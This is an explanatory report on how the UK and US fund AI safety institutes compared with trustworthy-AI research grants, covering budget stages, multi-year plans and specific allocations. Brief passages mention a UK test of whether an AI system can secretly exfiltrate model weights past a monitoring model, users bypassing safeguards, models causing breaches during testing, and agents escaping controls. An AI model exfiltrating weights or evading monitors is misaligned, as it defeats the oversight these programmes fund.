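# Government research budgets for AI safety institutes and for trustworthy AI

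## The two kinds of programme and how public money is counted

Governments pay for research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) through two kinds of programme. AI safety institutes, the best known of which are run by the United Kingdom and the United States, employ their own scientists to test the most capable AI models for severe risks. Research funders such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF), UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the European Commission give grants, mostly to universities, for work on "trustworthy AI", their term for AI that is fair, explainable, robust, private and accountable. People who argue over the balance between these programmes often compare sums that measure different things, such as a US president's budget request for one year and a seven-year European total.

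### Frontier risk and present harms

Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models, either because they help with weapons or cyberattacks or because people lose control of them. Present harms come from AI systems already in use and include discrimination, errors in public services, loss of privacy and misinformation.

The UK institute (UK AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, works mainly on frontier risk. According to the institute's *Our Research Agenda*, it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI capabilities make worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce. In its cyber testing, for example, staff work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to identify attacks that AI might make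 easier, then work out which skills a model would need to assist in them. They turn those skills into tasks of rising difficulty, up to the level of a human expert, and have built more than 80 automated tests this way. The tests run quickly but often underestimate what a model can do, so specialists in security and AI also probe each model by hand to find out how little human help it needs to finish a task.

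Bias falls outside the institute's remit. Peter Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department dealt with bias through other initiatives, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. This scheme supports "socio-technical" remedies for discrimination, which change how people use a system as well as the software. For example, a project might compare the error rates for men and women of a tool that ranks job applicants, then observe how recruiters use the rankings. Both checks are needed because bias can come from unrepresentative data, an organisation's habits, or the way a person reads the output.

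The two kinds of programme overlap. In his letter, Kyle also assigned the institute work on fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals already use AI to commit. The US institute, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a mixed remit too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the job of testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and of assessing foreign systems and the state of international competition.

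"Trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI", which funders use in much the same way, are harder to classify. An influential definition comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that houses the US institute. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it works accurately and dependably, it is safe, it is secure enough to withstand attacks and recover from them, its makers are open about it and answer for its results, people can understand its output, it protects privacy, and it treats people fairly. Fairness and privacy belong with present harms, but safety and security also include problems that UK AISI studies as frontier risks. NIST's account of safety includes the ability to shut down a system that departs from its intended behaviour, and its account of security covers theft of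 the model itself. One UK AISI test checks whether an AI system can smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model detecting it.

The European definition is just as broad. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, included human oversight and technical robustness alongside privacy and non-discrimination. It also included environmental well-being, which is neither a frontier risk nor a present harm as defined above. A grant for trustworthy AI may therefore pay for a study of biased lending, a defence against attacks on models, or a method of explaining a model's decisions that helps with both frontier risk and present harms. A programme whose results bear on both is dual-purpose. Counting all trustworthy-AI money under present harms will overstate spending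 on them, by an amount that depends on how much of the money is dual-purpose.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research spending, recommends that governments classify a programme by its main purpose rather than its content. In the manual's example, a fuel cell for remote military posts counts as defence, even though the engineering concerns energy, because the defence ministry pays for it to defend the country. The rule helps less with AI because funders often give "trustworthy AI" itself as the purpose.

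### What a pound buys

An institute spends most of its money inside government, on staff and testing. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and its research agenda describes hiring from leading companies as well as universities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the staff include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. They do three things that outside researchers usually cannot: test models before release, work with the intelligence agencies, and keep some methods secret because publishing them would be dangerous.

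An institute's budget doesn't include everything it uses. Companies give UK AISI early access to their models, and the institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing in national facilities. Leaving out this computing understates the institute's cost, but adding the full amount to its budget would exaggerate its resources, because other researchers also use the machines. The OECD advises counting purchases of research equipment as research funding and, where possible, listing them separately, since a single large machine can distort a comparison between years.

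A grant funder employs few researchers of its own. It invites proposals through what is known as a call in Europe and a solicitation in the United States, asks experts to rank them, and pays universities to carry out the best. A university typically spends the money on doctoral students, junior researchers, part of a professor's time, equipment and overheads. Universities usually pay lower wages than institutes, which must compete with AI companies for staff, so a pound in grants tends to buy more hours of research. Grants also pay for training new researchers and for work that anyone can read. But a minister cannot ask a grant-holder to drop a three-year project and test a model that a company plans to release next week, and a grant does not provide access to that model.

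Equal budgets would therefore not mean the same amount or kind of research. The two channels also overlap, because UK AISI has more than £15 million in grants to give to outside teams. Adding the institute's budget to all the AI safety grants that British universities had received could count that money twice. The OECD warns that this can happen whenever one public body passes funds to another.

### From request to payment

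The amount of public money budgeted for a programme changes as it moves through government. The OECD distinguishes seven stages, from early forecasts to final payment. It lets countries choose which stage to measure, as long as they use it consistently, but suggests using the amounts that legislatures approve. For AI research programmes, the useful stages are the request, the authorisation, the appropriation or allocation, the call budget, the award, and the money spent.

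A request is the amount a president or a department asks for, and it has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) put the administration's request for NSF in fiscal year 2027 at $4.787 billion (54.7%) below the enacted 2026 level, but Congress was free to ignore it.

An authorisation is a US law that sets up a programme or lets it continue, and it may permit spending up to a certain level. According to the Congressional Budget Office, the typical wording is that "there is authorized to be appropriated" some amount. Despite this wording, an authorisation by itself "does not provide funding for government activities" (Congressional Research Service, 2020).

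An appropriation provides money by giving a federal agency budget authority, the legal power to commit a sum to a purpose. In Britain, Parliament votes money to departments, which then allocate it to the bodies they fund. These allocations can change. When the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its research plans to 2029/30, it warned that the figures were a guide and might not match final spending. It also kept the freedom to move money between years and to take it from funding calls that attract too few applicants (DSIT, 2025).

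Even at a single stage of the budget process, the total can depend on what is counted. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives NIST's funding figures for 2026 and 2027. Congress enacted $1,847.1 million for 2026. For 2027, the administration requested $854.0 million, and the House of Representatives' draft contained $1,299.8 million. The enacted total included $663.2 million for projects that Congress itself had specified, many of them outside NIST. Without those projects, it was $1,183.9 million. The administration's request is therefore a 54% cut from the full enacted total, or a 28% cut if those projects are excluded from it.

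The remaining stages concern the funder and the researchers. A call budget is the amount the funder expects to award, though the actual awards may total less. An award commits the funder to pay. In US budget language, this legally binding commitment is called an "obligation". Spending, or "outlays", comes last, when money reaches the university's account. Grants run for several years, so some payments can come long after the award. If an agency does not commit its money within the period the law allows, often one year or a few, the money lapses.

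An invented example shows how much the figures for one programme can differ. Suppose a US agency asks for $40 million for one fiscal year to study errors in software that decides benefit claims. Congress passes a law authorising that sum but later votes to provide only $24 million. The agency keeps $2 million to run the competition and publishes a call for proposals for the remaining $22 million. Too few good proposals arrive, so it awards only $18 million, in three-year grants. By the end of the first year, the universities have drawn $4 million.

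| Stage | Amount | How a report might describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $40 million | "The agency seeks $40 million" |
| Authorisation | $40 million | "Congress authorises $40 million" |
| Appropriation | $24 million | "Congress provides $24 million" |
| Call budget | $22 million | "A $22 million competition opens" |
| Awards | $18 million | "Universities win $18 million" |
| Spent in the first year | $4 million | "Spending reached $4 million" |

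All six descriptions are accurate, yet they give five different sizes for one programme, and the largest is ten times the smallest. Official statistics differ in the same way. *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified*, from NCSES, the US government's science statistics centre, explains that the President's Budget reports federal research funding as budget authority, whereas the centre's own survey reports obligations. NSF describes budget authority as a ceiling on both obligations and outlays, so a figure for outlays will often look smaller even when nobody has cut funding.

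### Three calendars

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025. Congress often approves the money late. On 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, President Trump signed the act that funds NIST and NSF for that year. During such gaps Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which typically keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level. Work on different years' budgets also overlaps. In June 2026, while NIST still had 2026 money to spend, Congress was working on the 2027 budget and the agency was preparing its request for 2028.

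Britain's financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March and is written with both calendar years, as in 2026/27. Spending reviews set budgets for several years at a time, which gives funders more certainty than an annual vote but also produces large totals that can make annual increases look bigger than they are. Under DSIT's plans, UKRI will receive £38.6 billion over the four years to 2029/30, or about £9.6 billion a year, compared with £8.8 billion in 2025/26.

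The European Union plans research in seven-year framework programmes, and the current one, Horizon Europe, covers 2021 to 2027. The Commission divides it into work programmes, most lasting two years, which contain the individual calls. Projects funded near the end will continue well after 2027. Britain pays to take part in Horizon Europe, so its own plans to 2029/30 have to include two years of a successor programme. The EU had not settled that programme's budget or scope when DSIT published the plans. Britain's contribution can also be counted twice, once as British spending and again in a European grant.

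US fiscal year 2026 overlaps with Britain's 2025/26 for six months and with its 2026/27 for the other six. For programmes that change slowly, this mismatch matters much less than confusing annual sums with multi-year ones.

### Rules for comparing the sums

Four rules make the figures comparable, and the comparisons in the sections that follow keep to them.

The first is to annualise, which means dividing a multi-year total by the number of years it covers. The $18 million in the invented example, spread over three-year grants, becomes $6 million a year. The OECD instead assigns multi-year money to the year or years in which the government budgets it. That suits national accounts, but a funder that budgets for one large call every three years would appear to provide a lot of money in one year and none in the next two. However, annualising hides growth. DSIT plans £1,220 million over four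 years for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a funder of high-risk projects. The average is £305 million a year, but the yearly sums rise from £220 million to £400 million.

Any converted sum should appear next to the amount in its original currency. A British budget of £100 million is worth $125 million at one plausible exchange rate and $135 million at another, so a reader who sees only the dollar figures could mistake the difference for new money.

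Public money also needs to be counted separately from partners' money. Companies and charities often add to a government programme, and announcements tend to give the combined figure. The OECD gives the example of a government institute with a budget of 10 million, of which outside clients pay 3 million for contract research. Only the other 7 million counts as government funding. Free computing or model access from a company may be very valuable to researchers, but it is a poor measure of what a government chose to spend.

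The last rule is never to treat a request as funding when comparing it with an appropriation. The Congressional Research Service reasonably compares requests with the previous year's appropriations to see what an administration wants, but such a comparison can't show how the balance between programmes has changed. Anyone who compared a safety institute's enacted budget with the request for NSF in April 2026 would have concluded that university grants had lost more than half their money, although Congress had not made those cuts.

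## The UK institute's budget from 2023 to 2030

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. Ministers asked it to help Britain build and adopt foundation models, which are large models that companies adapt for many uses, and to help make them safe. Safety soon became its main work. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into an institute and promised to keep funding it at the 2024/25 rate for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

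The £100 million was a starting sum, not an annual budget. If the taskforce and the institute had spent all of it in 2023/24 and 2024/25, they would have averaged £50 million a year, but a new body spends little until it has hired people. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26, the first figure comparable with those for later years. By then the institute had a new name and, officially, a narrower remit.

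### The renaming of February 2025

Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In November 2023, the government had included social harms such as bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore.

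Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". If that was true, the institute must have spent little time on bias before dropping it, and its early output suggests the same. Its first test results, published in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards. The renaming therefore probably ended a commitment that the institute had done little to carry out. It still mattered for the balance of public research, because other programmes now had to cover bias with no prospect of help from the government's best-resourced team of AI testers.

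DSIT also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. The team's first tasks included finding ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute was also to assess frontier risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces.

The institute therefore still studies several present harms. *AI Security Institute* (Lloyd, 2025), a minister's answer to a question in the House of Lords, lists criminal misuse alongside cyber risks, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous systems. The institute's research agenda also covers AI's influence on people's beliefs and emotions, and the resilience of a society that relies on AI in services such as finance and energy. In October 2026 the institute's home page featured a study of AI persuasion published in *Science*. The researchers had people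 discuss political issues with chatbots and measured how much their opinions changed. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which is relevant to misinformation today as much as to manipulation by more capable systems later.

Counting the institute's whole budget as frontier-risk research overstates that spending somewhat, because the institute also works on fraud, child abuse and persuasion. These appear to be a minority of its work, but nobody publishes a budget for each of its teams.

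There is no sign that the renaming raised or lowered the budget. DSIT set the £66 million seven weeks later and called it "continued investment", without giving a figure for the previous year. DSIT planned a modest cut from April 2026, more than a year after the announcement in Munich, but did not link the cut to the renaming.

### A flat plan to 2030

The government settled the institute's longer-term funding in the spending review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million of the £2 billion allocated to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the British AI industry and the use of AI in public services. The £2 billion was also to cover a twentyfold expansion of national AI computing and up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies.

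In October 2025 DSIT divided the £240 million equally over four years, giving £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. That is £6 million less than in 2025/26, a cash cut of about 9%. The department explained in a footnote that the money reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations", so it made no provision for growth. It did not explain how £60 million would maintain operations that had cost £66 million the year before. The 2025/26 figure may have included one-off costs such as a round of grants, or the department may have expected the institute to save money elsewhere.

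Inflation makes the cut larger. The Treasury adjusts public spending with the GDP deflator, a measure of prices across the whole economy. If the deflator rises by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy what £55.4 million bought in 2025/26, so the real cut will be 16%. At 3% a year, it would be 19%. The institute's own costs may rise faster than either rate because it must compete with AI companies for staff.

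Only two of the nine lines in DSIT's table are lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, the institute's budget and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes. The EU contribution falls for technical reasons, including the end of a temporary scheme that had covered British researchers' EU grants. UKRI's budget rises by 13% in cash terms over the same period.

UKRI has £9,220 million for 2026/27, about £154 for every £1 that goes to the institute. That ratio is a poor measure of priorities in AI, because UKRI also pays for medicine, physics and every other field. A closer comparison is with UKRI's funding aimed directly at AI, which the government's announcement *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* put at £1.6 billion over four years. That is £400 million a year, against £60 million for the institute. This comparison is still loose, because UKRI's sum also covers AI for detecting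 railway faults and analysing brain scans, and only part of it goes to programmes on responsible AI.

### The £120 million added in 2026

The plan for flat funding lasted about a year. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which would increase its four-year allocation by half. The Treasury wants the institute to test new systems, share what it learns and develop technical standards for reducing risks. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that John Healey, the chancellor, confirmed the sum on Budget day.

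The increase followed a few months of AI security problems. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported it alongside incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security breaches during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The trade body techUK had also asked for a larger institute budget in its submission to the Treasury, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

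HM Treasury did not give a period for the £120 million, so the annual increase is uncertain. In the same release, it promised £23 million "over the next three years" to the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth. If the AI Security Institute's money also covers three years, from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it adds £40 million a year and brings the annual budget to £100 million. If spending starts in 2026/27, the annual budget averages £90 million over four years. A longer period would make the annual increase smaller. The table uses the three-year assumption, with inflation at 2% a year.

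| Financial year | DSIT's plan of October 2025 | That plan in 2025/26 prices | Plan with £120 million spread over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66m | £66.0m | £66m |
| 2026/27 | £60m | £58.8m | £60m |
| 2027/28 | £60m | £57.7m | £100m |
| 2028/29 | £60m | £56.5m | £100m |
| 2029/30 | £60m | £55.4m | £100m |
| Total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240m | £228m | £360m |

On these assumptions, the institute would have about 50% more cash in 2027/28 than in 2025/26. Even if the actual schedule differs, £60 million a year is no longer a good guide to its resources up to 2030, and comparisons based only on the October 2025 plan will understate those resources.

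A cut elsewhere in the Budget could take back a little of the increase. British public accounts count research and development as capital spending, the money meant to produce growth later. Coe (2026) explains in *The Budget* that departments must cut their capital budgets by 1% over four years to help pay for defence, and by a further 1% from 2027/28 to 2029/30. He estimates that BIST, which has taken over from DSIT, will lose around £1 billion of its £62 billion. How BIST will divide the cuts is unlikely to be clear until the 2027 spending review. A 2% cut would take £1.2 million a year from the institute's original £60 million. The greater danger for grant-funded research is that BIST protects the institute and makes the savings in UKRI, which receives most of BIST's capital budget.

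### Staff, computing and grants

DSIT's plans show the institute as a single line, with no division between staff, computing and grants, so any breakdown is a rough estimate. If each technical employee costs £150,000 a year, including pension and employer's taxes, 100 of them cost £15 million, less than a quarter of the 2025/26 budget. Total staff costs are higher, because the institute has more than 100 technical staff and also employs policy, security and administrative staff. Still, the estimate suggests that a good deal of the money goes on other things, such as computing, contractors and grants.

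The institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of national supercomputers for AI, but another budget funds it. In its 2025/26 allocations, DSIT put the resource under UKRI's £2,798 million for programmes that cut across the research councils. The institute would pay for any computing it rents from commercial providers out of its own budget.

Grants are easier to trace because the institute has announced each of its three grant schemes separately. The schemes differ in how much of their funding is British public money.

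The systemic safety grants came first. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the government announced £8.5 million for research on what happens when whole sectors come to depend on AI, rather than on how one model behaves in a test. It opened a first round of £4 million that October, with up to £200,000 for each project, and ran the scheme with UKRI. Applicants could propose work on deepfakes and misinformation or on failures of AI in health care and finance. Of all the institute's funding, these grants most clearly serve both AI safety and trustworthy AI, because a hospital needs to know how an AI tool fails whether it is an ordinary classifier or the most capable model on the market.

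The second scheme, the Challenge Fund, opened on 5 March 2025, three weeks after the renaming. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* put it at £5 million, again with a limit of £200,000 per project, which is enough for at least 25 projects. The fund covers misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems and human control over systems that act by themselves. Researchers and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, so some of the money may pay for research outside the UK. Raywood's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reported that the institute would favour proposals that could not go ahead without its support.

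The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, is larger and has many more funders. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when the systems are too capable for people to check all their work. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists backers including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud-computing business and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). By February 2026, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), total funding had passed £27 million and the project was supporting 60 research teams in eight countries. Another round was due later that year. OpenAI had promised about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total. There is no comparable figure for Microsoft, which also contributed, or for the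 other partners.

The £27 million cannot be counted as British public spending because it includes money from companies and charities, as well as Canadian public money. Some of the support also came as computing credits, which Amazon offered researchers instead of cash. ARIA's share is British public money, but it is already included in ARIA's own budget.

It is less clear how much of the three schemes' funding comes out of the institute's core budget. The AI Security Institute counts more than £15 million of grants as part of its own work. If that figure covers all three schemes, the institute contributes only a small amount to the Alignment Project, because the systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund together come to £13.5 million. But the figure may instead refer to the Alignment Project, which was also £15 million at launch. DSIT's plans contain no separate line for any of the schemes.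 It is safest to assume that the institute's own share is inside its core budget and to add nothing for it. Spread over three years, £15 million would be £5 million a year, or 8% of the 2025/26 budget. On that estimate, the institute spends more than 90% of its money on its own operations.

### ARIA and the rest of the British money

Britain also spends public money on frontier risk outside the institute. The main research programme is Safeguarded AI, to which ARIA gave £59 million. Over four years that would be just under £15 million a year, about a quarter of the institute's planned budget before the 2026 increase.

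In Safeguarded AI, ARIA's researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within agreed limits when it does a particular job, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. Testing can't provide this proof, because a model that shows no dangerous behaviour when the institute's staff probe it may still behave dangerously in a situation they did not try.

Engineers, with help from AI, first build a mathematical model of the grid, including what is uncertain about it. They then write the limits in the same mathematical language, such as a maximum chance of a blackout in a given year. A powerful AI system, kept isolated, designs software to control the grid and produces a proof that the software will respect those limits. A much simpler program then checks the proof. People can trust the result without understanding or trusting the AI system that designed the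 software, because the checker rejects any proof that contains an error.

The weak point is the model of the grid, because a proof covers only what the model contains. If the engineers leave out how households respond to a price rise, the software could keep within every limit in the model and still cause a blackout. Supporters reply that the approach at least puts the assumptions in writing, where other experts can challenge them. It is also far from certain that anyone can build good enough models of hospitals, cities or other systems in which people's behaviour matters a great deal. If the method works even for narrow engineering problems, though, it will help with ordinary software failures as well as with frontier risk, which makes this another dual-purpose programme.

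ARIA has room to spend more on AI safety. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) put the agency's first five-year budget at £800 million, or £160 million a year, and DSIT plans to nearly double that average over the four years to 2029/30. Safeguarded AI received about 7% of the first budget. None of the new money is reserved for AI safety, and ARIA's programme directors have unusual freedom to choose their subjects, so a larger budget does not guarantee more research on frontier risk.

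A smaller body, the Laboratory for AI Security Research, started in November 2024 with £8.22 million of government money to study how hostile states might use AI in cyberattacks and how Britain could defend itself. By techUK's count, the 2026 Budget provides more than £415 million for AI security, of which the institute's £120 million is 29%. Most of the rest pays for defences that use AI, and only part pays for research on the dangers of AI models.

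| New item in the 2026 Budget | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A £100m laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, and £65m for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for companies |
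| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Monitoring AI agents that escape their intended controls, and responding to incidents |

The last item, which is not part of techUK's £415 million, is the closest to the institute's own subject. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) described its job as investigating and responding to incidents with rogue agents, which is closer to an emergency service than to a research programme. The biosecurity laboratory is harder to classify because it would be as useful against a natural epidemic as against a weapon designed with the help of AI. Under the OECD's rule of classifying a programme by its main purpose, it counts as health security. OpenAI and Anthropic have also offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, which do not count as public money.

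A narrow count of British research on frontier risk includes the institute and Safeguarded AI. Together they come to about £75 million a year under the October 2025 plan, and perhaps £115 million a year once the new money arrives. The four other items in the 2026 Budget total £335 million. If that money is also spread over three years, including it would add about £112 million a year and roughly double the total, with most of the increase going to cyber defence and disease surveillance.

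## The US institute's budget within NIST

Congress does not vote on a separate budget for the US institute. It gives money to NIST, sets part of it aside for AI, and limits how much of that part the institute may have. For fiscal year 2026, NIST put the institute's share at $11.0 million out of $56.0 million for all its AI work. The institute's share is about 1.3% of the money for NIST's laboratory programmes, which also maintain the country's measurement standards and study subjects such as fire safety and quantum computing.

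### The record since fiscal 2024

The Biden administration announced the institute in November 2023, several months after sending Congress its budget request for fiscal 2024. The request therefore contained nothing for the institute, but Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on setting it up. NIST had to find the money while its total funding fell, by its own figures, from $1,627.3 million in 2023 to $1,460.0 million in 2024.

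For 2025 the administration requested just under $50 million for the institute. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted more than 90 backers of NIST's overall request, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. Congress did not provide the requested increase. It passed none of the regular spending bills for 2025, as *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026) reports, and a continuing resolution kept agencies running for the whole year.

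The Trump administration then proposed deep cuts. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, it requested no increase for any programme and 17% less for the laboratories than in 2024, although it named AI as a field in which NIST should keep investing. Congress rejected most of the cuts and again allowed up to $10 million for the institute.

In 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, also awarded NIST $10 million for the institute from its Technology Modernization Fund. GSA transferred $5.7 million to NIST's research account that year and $4.3 million in 2025. NIST's budget documents give the purpose of these transfers only as IT modernisation, but they are probably the same money, because they add up to exactly $10 million.

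These transfers may also explain why estimates of the institute's budget differ. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the AI safety institute's operating budget at $15 million. An allocation of $10 million plus the 2025 transfer would come to $14.3 million.

| Fiscal year | Request for the institute | What Congress provided | Transfer from GSA to NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, because the request came before the institute | Up to $10m | $5.7m |
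| 2025 | Just under $50m | No increase, under a year-long continuing resolution | $4.3m |
| 2026 | No increase for any NIST programme | Up to $10m, of at least $55m for AI at NIST | None |
| 2027 | $27m or $28m, depending on the NIST document | No full-year act by early December 2026 | None planned |

### A floor for AI and a ceiling for the institute

Congress set out the 2026 sums in a joint explanatory statement, in which House and Senate negotiators tell agencies how to use the money in a spending act. According to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST was to have "no less than $55,000,000" to continue its AI research and measurement science. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was to expand the work through the institute.

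"No less than" sets a minimum, so NIST may spend more than $55 million on AI if it can find the money, but not less. "Up to" sets a maximum, so NIST doesn't have to spend anything on the institute. NIST would follow both instructions if it gave the institute $10 million and spent $45 million on other AI research, or if it gave the institute $1 million and spent $54 million on the rest. It would break the first instruction if it cut AI research to $50 million to pay for work on quantum computing, and the second if it gave the institute $20 million of the $55 million.

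The wording therefore protects AI research at NIST much better than it protects the institute. An explanatory statement is not a law, but Congress directed the agencies in this act to follow it. They also need approval for some transfers of money between programmes. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, an agency may not cut more than 5% of the money or staff supporting a programme without asking Congress first. That could help the institute once NIST has assigned it a sum, but it would not oblige NIST to assign the full $10 million.

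NIST assigned $56.0 million to AI and $11.0 million to the institute, each $1 million more than the amount in the statement. It most likely added $1 million from its general laboratory funds and gave it to the institute, which the floor allows. Both sets of figures leave $45 million for NIST's other AI work.

### The request for 2027

The Trump administration's request for 2027 would more than double the institute's budget, but two NIST documents give different totals. In their slides, Gates and Szakal show its budget rising from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $16 million to a base of $11 million, for a total of $27 million.

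The difference appears to come from inflation. NIST's total AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. About $0.9 million of the increase would cover higher costs across all the AI work, and the remaining $16.1 million would be new money for the institute. The slides seem to count the whole increase as the institute's, while the budget submission counts only the new money.

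On either figure, NIST's other AI research would get barely more cash than in 2026. The institute's share of the AI budget would rise from 20% to between 37% and 38%.

Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, to find out what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations, with the stated aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". NIST wants to create 34 posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for specialists in offensive cyber operations. The highest salary is $169,279. Pay and benefits would come to $5.1 million in 2027, less than a third of the increase, partly because NIST assumes that recruitment delays will leave a quarter of the staff time unfilled. Research contracts would take another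 $3.0 million and equipment $1.8 million.

NIST expects the institute to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029 it expects twelve with the increase and five without it. Congress can check these targets, but they are a crude measure of the institute's work because a report could cover one narrow test or months of work on several models.

Cuts elsewhere in NIST would pay for this growth. The administration asked for $729.2 million for the laboratory programmes, down from $843.9 million in 2026. Because the AI budget would grow, the rest of the laboratory budget would shrink by about 17%. Quantum research would lose $29.5 million after the adjustment for inflation, and biotechnology $20.4 million.

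The House bill would leave the laboratories with even less, $725.4 million. House Appropriations Committee Democrats describe this as $119 million below the 2026 level. The bill would give NIST's research account $1,000.0 million in all, more than the administration requested, but $274.6 million of that is for projects chosen by members of Congress.

The House also kept $175 million for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advises small manufacturers. The administration wanted to close the network, so the House total without members' projects is higher than the request even though the laboratories would get $3.8 million less.

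NIST could give the institute a larger budget under the House bill, because the bill's total for the laboratories does not determine how NIST divides the money. But raising NIST's AI budget to $73.0 million would require slightly larger cuts to the rest of the laboratories than the administration proposed. The institute's increase depends on whether Congress also wants to move money from other sciences to AI testing.

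### Where Congress stood in December 2026

On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill for NIST, NSF and related agencies. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI, quantum science and advanced manufacturing among the fields NIST should support, but it gives no figure for the institute. The committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research as a way to make America more competitive.

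None of this has legal force yet. The Senate Appropriations Committee's text is marked as a draft for the committee's own use before markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. The House and Senate would still have to agree on one version and send it to the president.

Until then, NIST depends on a continuing resolution. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reports that the president signed the current one on 2 September and that it expires on 11 December. Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*, explains that an extension would leave out new programmes unless Congress made an exception. The White House requested several exceptions, including more than $21 billion for submarines and $5 billion for missile defence, but Rosenberg describes none for the institute.

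The wait could last well into 2027. *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), an article by the law firm Akin, reports that the White House budget office has prepared for another stopgap until 31 March. It adds that the delay would let the incoming Democratic majorities in Congress reopen the spending levels.

Under a stopgap of that length, the institute would receive about $5.5 million for half a year, at the 2026 rate. If Congress then approved $27 million for the full year, the institute would have $21.5 million left for six months and would still have to advertise most of its 34 new posts. NIST would not necessarily lose the money it failed to commit in time, since it carried $81.0 million of research money from 2025 into 2026. The delay would mainly reduce the number of tests in 2027, at a time when companies release new models every few weeks.

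### Bills that would authorise more

Several bills would give the institute a basis in law and set its funding level. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), drafted in June, would establish a centre on AI by amending a 2020 law on the government's AI research. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that on 25 June the committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the existing institute into law.

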